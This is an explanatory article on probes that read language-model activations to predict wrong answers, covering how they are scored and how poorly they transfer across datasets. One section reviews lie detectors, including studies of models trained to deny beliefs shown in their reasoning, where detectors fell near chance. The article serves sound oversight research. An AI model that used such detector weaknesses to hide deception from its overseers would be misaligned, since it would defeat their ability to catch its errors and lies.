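# When internal error probes keep working outside the datasets they were trained on

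## What an internal error probe is and how it is tested

An internal error probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations and predicts whether the model's answer is wrong. Activations, or hidden states, are numbers the model computes while it processes text, and the user doesn't see them. The model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. The two models in Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A probe takes one or a few of these vectors and outputs an estimated probability that the answer is wrong.

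Overseers, the people responsible for catching a model's mistakes before they do harm, like probes partly because the model already computes its activations when it answers, so a probe adds only a small calculation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that matched monitors made from full language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Those probes detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs misuse probes in Gemini, but the saving would be the same for an error probe.

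A trained probe also needs no reference answer. Someone must know the right answers to the training questions, but the probe can then run on any question. In principle, it could flag errors that people have no way to check, which is the use that matters most for safety. But its training labels came from questions people could check, so a probe used on uncheckable work is always operating outside its training data.

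### Early work

According to Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Bengio and Alain introduced linear probes in image recognition by training simple classifiers to predict what a picture showed from the inner layers of two image networks.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early landmark in research on predicting language models' errors. They asked a model whether its own proposed answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "True". They also added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. Given one question that the 52-billion-parameter model usually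 got right and one that it usually got wrong, the new output scored the first one higher about 86% of the time. This output was not strictly a probe, because they retrained the whole model along with it.

Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They ran the sentences through two language models and, without changing the models, trained a small neural network on each one's activations to tell true sentences from false ones. They always tested the network on a topic it had not been trained on. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

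### Building a probe

The recipe in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) is close to standard:

1. Collect questions with known answers. One of theirs is "What is the capital of Connecticut?", with "Hartford" as the reference.
2. Put each question to the model and let it answer in its own words.
3. Compare the answer with the reference and label it right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues drop refusals, which are too easy to spot.
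4. Store the activation *h* at one chosen layer and one chosen token.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from *h*, then score it on answers kept out of the fitting.

The logistic regression is one line of mathematics:

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and *b* shifts the total. The sigmoid then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting means finding the *w* and *b* that give high probability to the training labels, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures only how far along that direction an activation lies.

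*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses the same formula for a related purpose, gives the usual reason for choosing a linear probe: it is simple enough to read what a state encodes rather than learn the task itself. Azaria and Mitchell's network is somewhat larger, but it could memorise only a little. When they shuffled the labels at random, it reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, against 86.4% with the real labels.

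### Scoring a probe

Suppose a probe has scored six held-out answers, three of them wrong.

| Answer | Truth | Probe's p(error) |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.90 |
| B | wrong | 0.70 |
| C | right | 0.60 |
| D | wrong | 0.40 |
| E | right | 0.30 |
| F | right | 0.10 |

To raise alarms, an overseer has to choose a threshold, the score above which an answer counts as suspect. At 0.5, the probe flags A, B and C. Its true-positive rate, the share of wrong answers flagged, is 2 out of 3, and its false-positive rate, the share of right answers flagged, is 1 out of 3. The probe's operating point is this pair of rates at the threshold actually in use. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches D without adding a false alarm. Raising it to 0.65 clears C but still misses D.

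AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The table has nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The probe scores the wrong answer higher in eight of them (it fails on D against C), so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

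Researchers prefer AUROC to plain accuracy for two reasons. First, right and wrong answers are rarely equal in number. If the error rate (the share of answers that are wrong) is 10%, a useless probe that never flags an error is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5. Second, as Bajwa and Poesio stress, accuracy requires a fixed threshold, and a given threshold doesn't mean the same thing across different kinds of probe or datasets.

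A probe is calibrated when its probabilities match the observed error rates, so about 70% of the answers it scores around 0.7 should be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten equal-sized groups and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequency. The six answers in the table are too few for that, but their scores add up to 3.0 and three of them were wrong, so the probe is right on average. Halving every score would leave the order and the AUROC unchanged, but the probe would then predict an error rate of 25% instead of the true 50%, and it would never flag an answer at a threshold of 0.5. A shift in scores on a new dataset can likewise make a probe poorly calibrated even if it still ranks answers well.

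### Token, layer and label

The recipe leaves three choices open, and each can change what the probe learns.

A language model reads from left to right, so an activation can depend only on the text up to its own token. At the end of the question, before the model has written anything, the activation can reflect the question and what the model has stored on the subject, but not the answer it will happen to give. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, still predicted success from this position in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether code the model has not yet written will pass its tests.

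Some of this may only reflect the difficulty of the question. In the coding experiment, prompt length alone gave 0.657. *HARISSA* (2026) adds a text baseline, a classifier given only the words of the question and no activations. It reached 0.74 on a set of mixed reasoning tasks and 0.53, hardly above chance, on medical questions. So much of the difficulty of the reasoning tasks shows in their wording, while the difficulty of the medical questions seems to depend on whether the model has learned the fact. Kadavath and colleagues had the same concern in 2022, so they compared two models of equal size but different training data on questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model's predicted chance of success was only about 6 points higher on the questions that it alone got right.

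Later tokens can reflect the answer too. Probes often read the last token of the answer. Orgad and colleagues prefer the exact answer tokens ("Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut), which usually give better scores but require a separate step to find. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) read the line break just after the answer. They could predict from it, more accurately than from the model's stated confidence, which of its own errors the model would report when asked to check its work.

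Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by trial and error. *LUMOS* (2026) fits one logistic regression per layer and keeps the layer with the best AUROC on a development set, which is data reserved for such choices. Orgad and colleagues find that middle to later layers often work best, but the best layer can change with the text. In one model Azaria and Mitchell tested, it was the 20th for sentences the researchers supplied and the 28th for sentences the model had written, and they say they have no good guess why.

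A probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark as errors, so the labeling method deserves more attention than it gets. The easiest method is string matching. Orgad and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer before any wrong alternative; they checked this by hand and found it accurate on nearly all their datasets. For code, researchers can run a test suite. For free text, many now ask another language model to judge, which can work well. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three human experts on 97% of a 200-example sample.

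Labels from a language-model judge can also be badly wrong. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers from three models and compared the results with labels from seven language-model judges. The judges' labels depended heavily on their instructions. If the reference answer is "Shakespeare" and a model answers "Shakespeare, around 1600", a judge looking for anything the reference does not support will mark the date as an error, but a judge looking for false claims will accept it. Of the 147 answers from one model that the human annotator had accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 under the first kind of instruction and 40 under the second. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less. A judge's strength is not enough to tell whether its labels are accurate, so someone has to check them against human labels.

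Bad labels can also make detectors look better than they are. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested existing error detectors that need no training, replacing labels based on word overlap with labels from a language-model judge, which are closer to human opinion. One detector's score fell by more than 30%. Sometimes the label measures something other than error. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that many answers labelled wrong in his own earlier mathematics data had been cut off by the token limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. When the limit was raised to 448, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable result were correct.

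### Errors, false statements and lies

Papers in this literature often use one name for three different targets. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and says Sydney. An error probe should flag the answer whatever the reason for the mistake. A lie detector should flag it only if the model has the right answer available and says Sydney anyway, perhaps because it was instructed to mislead. A truth probe doesn't need an answer from the model. It classifies a sentence that someone types, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", as the model reads it. Azaria and Mitchell's paper touches on all three. Its title refers to lying, its training data are sentences supplied by the researchers, and its proposed use is to catch false statements that the model generates.

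Lying is the hardest of the three to label, because the label depends on what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They point out that a model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it by reflex, without believing it. So they trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief while their answers denied it. On lies that researchers had prompted, detectors using activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, the range was 0.50 (chance) to 0.65.

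Other papers use different criteria for deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as whatever it says consistently as an ordinary assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it contradicts what it says as the assistant. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) compares a model's answers to a hard question and a simpler one about the same facts, and treats a contradiction as a sign of deception. The paper acknowledges that a model unable to answer the hard question would look the same.

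These distinctions matter because a probe for one target can misfire on another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a deception probe flagged a truthful reply in a scenario that set honesty against loyalty to a company. The probe may have learned to detect something like a departure from what the role calls for. A second probe, trained on more blatant lies, classified the same reply as honest. An error probe's target is whether the model's own answer is correct, so good results on lies or on statements supplied to the model are at best indirect evidence that a probe can detect errors.

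### Internal and external tests

An internal test uses held-out examples from the same dataset as the training data. Even this test is easy to get wrong. Kirin reports that in an earlier paper he built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, which put examples closely related to the test items in the training set and inflated the results. Splitting by question prevents this by keeping all answers to one question in the same set.

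A probe can do well on a clean internal test by recognising hard questions. Kirin's probe read activations from the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated any answer, and predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, the model's confidence in its own words, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted this about as well. He then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that difficulty could not help the probe, and it still scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. That figure comes from 73 pairs, and a language model fine-tuned on the same visible text did about as well. The evidence that the probe detects something besides difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence that this signal is found only in the activations.

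An external test uses data from a dataset, task or site (the source of a batch of data) that played no part in training or tuning. Transfer is how much of its internal performance a probe keeps on such a test without retraining. Test data can differ from the training data to varying degrees. Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics were new subjects, but most of the sentences came from the same kind of template. On 245 sentences that one of the models had written, accuracy at the 20th layer fell from 71% to 60%. Choosing a new threshold on some of those sentences raised it to 66%.

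## What happens when a probe is moved to another dataset

Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics were a mild test. By 2024 several groups had tested probes on datasets that differed more from the training data. Performance usually fell but stayed above chance, and some researchers took this as evidence that a model represents truthfulness in one universal way. Orgad and colleagues then tested this idea on a wider range of tasks than anyone before them and used a stricter comparison.

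### Ten datasets and a baseline that needs no training

The experiments used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. For TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, the model must answer factual questions from memory. Natural Questions and a second version of HotpotQA include a passage that contains the answer. For Winobias and Winogrande, the model must decide which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. For MNLI, it must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Math contains arithmetic word problems, and IMDB contains film reviews that the model must classify as positive or negative.

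The comparison was with the model's own output scores. When a model writes a token, it first gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and a low logit for the chosen token suggests doubt. The strongest of their logit baselines takes the exact answer tokens and keeps the lowest logit among them. It requires no training and no labelled examples. These are the internal results for one of the four models, Mistral-7B-Instruct:

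| Dataset | Probe's AUROC | Logit baseline's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA with passage | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with passage | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Winobias | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| MNLI | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Math | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The probe wins everywhere, sometimes by a huge margin. On Math, the probe for Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 0.95.

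Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine, which gives 90 transfers per model. Most of the scores were above 0.5, much as earlier work had found. But when they subtracted the logit baseline's score on the same test data, they found that a probe from another dataset rarely did better than the logits, which anyone running the model already has.

The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred with some success among the three sets that ask for facts from memory, and among Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which Orgad and colleagues group together as common-sense reasoning. The factual group is better evidence of transfer because probes there have to beat a logit baseline of around 0.75. On the common-sense sets the baseline is close to chance, so an AUROC of 0.60 would beat it.

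They conclude that a model has several skill-specific ways of representing truthfulness, and that the transfer seen earlier probably came from information already available in the logits. The second conclusion is a little stronger than the data support, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch different errors. A transferred probe that only ties with the logits might still help when combined with them. But on a new kind of task, the probe alone usually offers an overseer no advantage over the logits.

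### A score that hides reversed signals

Orgad and colleagues scored each transfer as max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), which still counts a signal with the wrong sign. They chose this score because they wanted to know whether a direction learned on one dataset carries any information about errors on another. Someone who has to act on the probe's alarms, however, needs the sign to be right.

Subtracting each of the six scores in the earlier example from 1 lowers the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.11, but the formula still returns 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe now flags D, E and F, which are one wrong answer and two right ones, so it misses two of the three errors. Flagging three answers at random would catch more errors on average. An overseer could flip the scores back, but discovering that they were reversed takes labelled answers from the new dataset, which transfer is meant to make unnecessary.

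The formula also cannot return a value below 0.5, so the fact that most transfers scored above 0.5 is very little evidence by itself. The argument therefore depends on the comparison with logits.

Strong reversals do occur. In the same paper, a baseline that averages the probabilities of the exact answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.02 for Mistral-7B on MNLI, which the formula would have turned into 0.98. The model almost always gave its wrong answers higher probabilities than its right ones. This was an untrained baseline on a single dataset, not a transferred probe, and the result may reflect a quirk in how the model writes its labels.

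Another choice also helped the transferred probes. For each test dataset, Orgad and colleagues picked the layer and token that worked best on that dataset, then trained the other datasets' probes at that position. The probes were therefore partly tuned on the test dataset, so the tests were not fully external. Both choices make the probes look better, which strengthens the evidence that they generally transfer poorly and somewhat weakens the evidence from the few successes.

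### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a cleaner external test. Their probes read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and they are even simpler than logistic regression. Average the activations for the questions the model went on to answer correctly, average those for the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

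The score of a new question is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

They trained on TriviaQA and also chose the layer there, on 10,000 questions that they did not use again. The other datasets had no influence on the probe. One asks for the birth year of a notable person, one for the country a city is in, and one for the country that won a given Olympic event. Another contains bare arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?". The last is GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps. The AUROCs were:

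| Model | TriviaQA (internal) | Birth years | Cities | Bare arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
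| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The probes transfer well to birth years and cities in all six models. Several scores on these datasets are higher than the score on the training dataset, presumably because right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart there. The probes do less well on medals, and on GSM8K they perform close to chance.

A lack of training data does not explain the probe's failure on GSM8K. A few thousand trivia questions were enough for its full performance elsewhere, and adding more never helped on GSM8K. The choice of layer explains only part of the failure, since the AUROCs were still between 0.548 and 0.678 with the best layer for GSM8K chosen after the fact. (Choosing the layer this way raised the 70B model's score on bare arithmetic from 0.835 to 0.979, which gives some idea of how much Orgad and colleagues' tuning may have helped.) The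 activations do contain some signal that the trivia direction misses. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for the TriviaQA direction. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* likewise found that probes trained on mathematics and coding tasks predict success before the model starts to write, and do so much better than question length or word frequencies.

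In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' own table, the trivia direction does very well on bare arithmetic, which makes it hard to accept as it stands their suggestion that factual and arithmetic correctness are distinct inside the model. The divide seems to be between questions the model answers in one step and problems that take several. On GSM8K, the models were prompted to give the final number without written working, and they got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems right.

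The direction may measure something like confidence of recall. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" usually scored at the extreme low end. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Bare arithmetic would also fit this reading, since the problems range from 5 plus 2 to 531 times 955 and the hard ones are easy to recognise. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence ranked them even better than the probe did (0.913). In a four-step problem, whether the model will make a mistake may not yet be settled when it reaches the end of the question. This reading is a guess, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

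Their text baseline, which uses a numerical summary of the question's wording, beat the probe on held-out TriviaQA questions in five of the six models, so anyone who tested only on TriviaQA would have preferred it. On cities it scored 0.66 to 0.71, well below the probe in every model. On bare arithmetic its scores ranged from 0.53 down to 0.337. The lowest score indicates a reversed signal, which Orgad and colleagues' formula would have converted to 0.663.

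These results don't contradict the comparison with logits. A question-only probe runs before the model generates any answer tokens, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had no answer logits to compare it with. Their results agree with Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer between factual recall tasks, and their test is stricter.

### From bare sums to word problems

GSM8K also appears in one of the clearest successes. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two three-digit numbers. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and in all but one of those the hundreds digit was wrong. The researchers built a set of 800 sums, some answered correctly and some not, and read the activation at the equals sign, just before the model writes the result.

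Some of their detectors work differently from an ordinary error probe. They train one probe to predict the hundreds digit that the model is about to write and another to predict the correct hundreds digit, and raise an alarm when the two disagree. For these digit probes they tried a circular form, since the activations for the ten digits lie roughly on a circle:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ / 2π

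The weights w₁ and w₂ project the activation onto a plane, and the angle θ gives the digit. Another detector, a small neural network, predicts right or wrong directly. Most of these detectors exceeded 90% accuracy on the bare sums, where guessing would give 50%.

Sun and colleagues then tested the detectors on GSM8K without retraining them. They kept only the problems that require just addition, replaced the numbers with random ones from 100 to 999, and had the model write each step as an equation. The detectors were about 85% accurate, nearly as good as detectors trained on the word problems themselves.

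This is real transfer, but between similar datasets. The operation, the size of the starting numbers, the equation format and the position of the probe all stayed the same, and only the surrounding story was new. When the model wrote its steps freely, mixing words and numbers, the best probe (trained this time on sums with numbers of up to five digits) reached 72% and the others 61% to 70%.

A detector trained on a narrow target can also miss errors. Sun and colleagues trained the detectors on the hundreds digit alone. In a later experiment that judged the whole number rather than one digit, the detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those (89%) were wrong. Their description suggests that roughly half of the 685 steps were wrong. If so, the detector missed close to half of the errors.

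Sun and colleagues' detectors differed from the trivia probe in two ways. They were trained on the same kind of slip they later had to find, and they read the model one token before the slip appeared. The trivia probe was trained on failures of memory and had to predict the outcome of a whole calculation before the calculation began. Because of differences like these, a dataset's name is a poor guide to whether a probe will work on it.

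### Transfer that works in one direction

A probe often transfers better from one dataset to another than in the reverse direction, so transfer can't depend only on how similar the two tasks are. Orgad and colleagues noticed an asymmetry between TriviaQA and Math that they could not explain, and Kumaran and colleagues found a larger one between TriviaQA and MNLI.

They worked with Gemma 3 27B, a larger model than Orgad and colleagues used. Their probe uses the model's activations at the line break after an answer to predict whether the model will output yes or no when asked if that answer is correct. For MNLI they used only the "neutral" items, because the model almost never revised its answers on the others.

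| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.986 | 0.587 |
| MNLI | 0.934 | 0.868 |

The MNLI probe did better on TriviaQA than on MNLI. The TriviaQA probe was almost perfect on TriviaQA but of little use on MNLI. The gap remained when Kumaran and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, with the MNLI probe scoring 0.897 on TriviaQA and the TriviaQA probe scoring 0.573 on MNLI.

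One suggested explanation is that the MNLI probe picks up a general feature of evaluation that is also present in trivia, while the TriviaQA probe fits details found only in TriviaQA. This is plausible but hard to check with one pair of tasks and one model.

The larger problem for error detection is that these probes predict the model's verdict on its own answer, and that verdict is often wrong. On TriviaQA the model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. On the MNLI items it rejected 66% of its wrong answers but also 45% of its right ones. A probe that reproduced these yes-or-no verdicts perfectly would detect actual errors with an AUROC of only about 0.65 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on MNLI. The 0.934 result therefore shows that a probe for the model's verdict can transfer across very different tasks, but it shows much less about whether an error probe can.

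Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. Among wrong answers that the model changed, these probes worked within each task but performed close to chance when transferred in either direction (0.547 and 0.477).

### Three models, three results

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a reason to doubt what the experiments so far might suggest, that probes transfer reliably at least between datasets of factual questions. Kazei tested three small models on three such datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA (questions generated from a database of facts), and his own ConfabQA, whose 784 questions range from well-known facts to events after the models' training data ends. His probes read the last token of the prompt. For each model, he trained one probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two without refitting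 anything, which gives six transfers per model.

His measure is the margin over the majority guess, the accuracy one gets by always predicting the more common outcome in the test set.

| Model | Average internal margin | Average margin after transfer | Share kept | Transfers that beat the majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% | 4 of 6 |
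| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% | 3 of 6 |

On this measure, Llama's probes keep most of their value and the other two models' probes lose all of it, but the averages exaggerate the contrast. Four of Gemma's six transfers beat the majority guess, by 8.3 points on average. Gemma's total is negative because of the other two, both tested on PopQA. The probe trained on ConfabQA classified 38.3% of the PopQA answers correctly and the one trained on TriviaQA 46.8%, while always guessing "wrong" would have scored about 80%. The ConfabQA probe must have labeled more than half of the wrong answers as right.

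Accuracy alone doesn't show why a probe fails on PopQA. The probe may have lost its ability to rank the answers, or it may still rank them well while all the scores have moved to the wrong side of the threshold. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' data, the trivia direction for Ministral 8B ranked answers to the cities questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but it classified only 50% of them correctly with the threshold carried over from the trivia training data. An AUROC for Gemma's two collapses would show which problem occurred. Accuracy also leaves little room for any probe to do well on PopQA, because about 87% of Llama's answers there count as wrong and even a perfect probe would beat always guessing "wrong" by only 13 points. Llama's single failed transfer was also to PopQA.

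Refusals may also explain part of Llama's success. For the correctness probe, Kazei counts a refusal as an error, and Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions and 32% of the TriviaQA ones, while Qwen refused fewer than 2% of either. Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals from their tests. Kazei found that refusals account for only about a sixth of Llama's advantage over text baselines in internal tests, but the transfer figures still include refusals.

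Two of Llama's best transfers also have a simpler explanation. Probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored 94.0% and 93.8% on ConfabQA. Llama answered 80.7% of ConfabQA's older questions correctly, but only 0.2% of those about events after its training data ends. Predicting "right" for every older question and "wrong" for every newer one would therefore score 92.6% without using any information about individual answers. The other three successful transfers, into TriviaQA and PopQA, beat the majority guess by about 17 points on average. Llama's probes therefore probably transfer better than the other models' probes, though the 81% figure overstates how well they transfer.

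Kazei attributes the difference to training. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Size seems less important, since on PopQA the probe for Qwen3-4B had about the same internal advantage over text baselines as the probe for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. But the three families differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet compared versions of one model trained with and without that stage.

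### What the successful transfers share

The best predictor of transfer in these experiments is whether the errors in the two datasets have the same cause. A probe trained on errors about forgotten trivia also detects errors about forgotten birth years, and a detector trained on addition errors detects the same errors in word problems. Probes trained on trivia don't transfer to multi-step problems, and much of the transfer between unrelated tasks in Orgad and colleagues' experiment also fails.

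The skill a task requires is hard to separate from its answer format. Trivia, birth years and cities all call for a short free answer, while the tasks in Orgad and colleagues' common-sense group all offer two or three options. IMDB is a partial exception. It also offers a fixed choice, but probes moved between it and the other tasks did no better than logits. This suggests that transfer depends on skill rather than format, although IMDB's logit baseline is also unusually hard to beat. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that format matters, because probe accuracy dropped when the model stopped writing neat equations, even though the skill stayed the same. Kumaran and colleagues' tasks differ in both skill and format, but their probe always predicts a yes or a no, which may be part of why one direction works so well.

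AUROC does not change merely because a dataset contains more errors, so a difference in error rate does not explain the near-chance scores on GSM8K. Error rates do affect accuracy and the margin over always guessing the majority class, and they probably account for some of the spread in Kazei's results.

Several cases still fit no pattern. The trivia probe works better on bare arithmetic, which shares neither subject nor skill with trivia, than on Olympic medals, which are also a matter of recall. Gemma's probes fail on PopQA even though all three of Kazei's datasets consist of factual questions. The asymmetries are the hardest to explain. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found TriviaQA the best dataset to train on and attribute this to its variety, but in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, probes transferred poorly from TriviaQA and well from MNLI, a much narrower task. The two studies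 differ in model, probe position and target, so any of these could explain the conflicting results.

A more decisive experiment would change one thing at a time. For example, researchers could ask the same model the same trivia questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form, then train a probe on one format and test it on the other. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to guess that a probe will transfer between datasets that require the same skill, but that guess still needs to be tested.

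### Larger models and models that reason

The largest model in these experiments is Llama 3.3 70B, which only Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used. Its probes transferred well across more pairs of datasets than those of any smaller model they tested, which is mildly encouraging, but its GSM8K score was 0.499, the lowest of the six. One model of that size is not enough to establish a trend.

The evidence on reasoning models is even more limited. DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B was trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prompted it for an immediate answer, as they did the other models. Kazei switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. These results therefore describe models answering without writing out their reasoning first, while people mostly rely on reasoning models for problems where immediate answers don't work.

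Long reasoning could make probes transfer better or worse. After a model has written several pages, its activations may contain much clearer signs of error, such as a contradiction or an abandoned attempt, and the same signs might appear in mathematics, law and code. But a probe that reads activations at the end of the question is then much further from the answer it has to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that a model's internal measure of difficulty differs from human difficulty, and that the difference grows with extended reasoning, so tasks that look alike to people may not be alike for a probe.

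The missing experiment is to train a probe on a reasoning model's full answers in one field, test it unchanged in several others, and report the AUROC with its sign, next to a logit baseline and a text baseline. It would also help to treat the same model with reasoning on and off as two separate cases, since users now change that setting often. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public, because only the developers have the activations for the others.

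## How medical image classifiers learned the hospital instead of the disease

A probe that fails on a new dataset may have learned to detect a confounder instead of errors. A confounder here is a property, such as the source or format of a question, that correlates with wrong answers in the training data. Medical imaging researchers encountered this problem years earlier. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them.

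Hospitals also keep records of which machine took an image, in which department and of whom, so researchers can check what a classifier relies on. Most terms in the medical studies have a counterpart for probes:

| Medical imaging | Error probes |
|---|---|
| Radiograph (X-ray image) | Activation vector |
| Disease | Wrong answer |
| Patient | Question |
| Hospital | Dataset |
| Scanner | Prompt format |
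| Prevalence (share of images showing the disease) | Error rate |

The match is loosest in the first row, because a radiograph is raw input, while an activation has already passed through many layers of a network. But some of the medical studies also fit a logistic regression to the activations of a frozen image network, which is almost exactly how an error probe works.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

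Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest radiographs for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

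They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. All NIH and Mount Sinai images of the same patient stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data. The Indiana images served only as an external test. The AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
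| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 when the test mixed their images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. These single-hospital scores are more informative than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 on external images, which is the result usually cited from this study.

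The mixture raises the score because AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative image, that the network ranks correctly. In the mixed test set, about three quarters of those pairs contain one image from each hospital, and nearly all of these cross-hospital pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia with an NIH patient without it. A network can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. The published figures imply that this network ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly.

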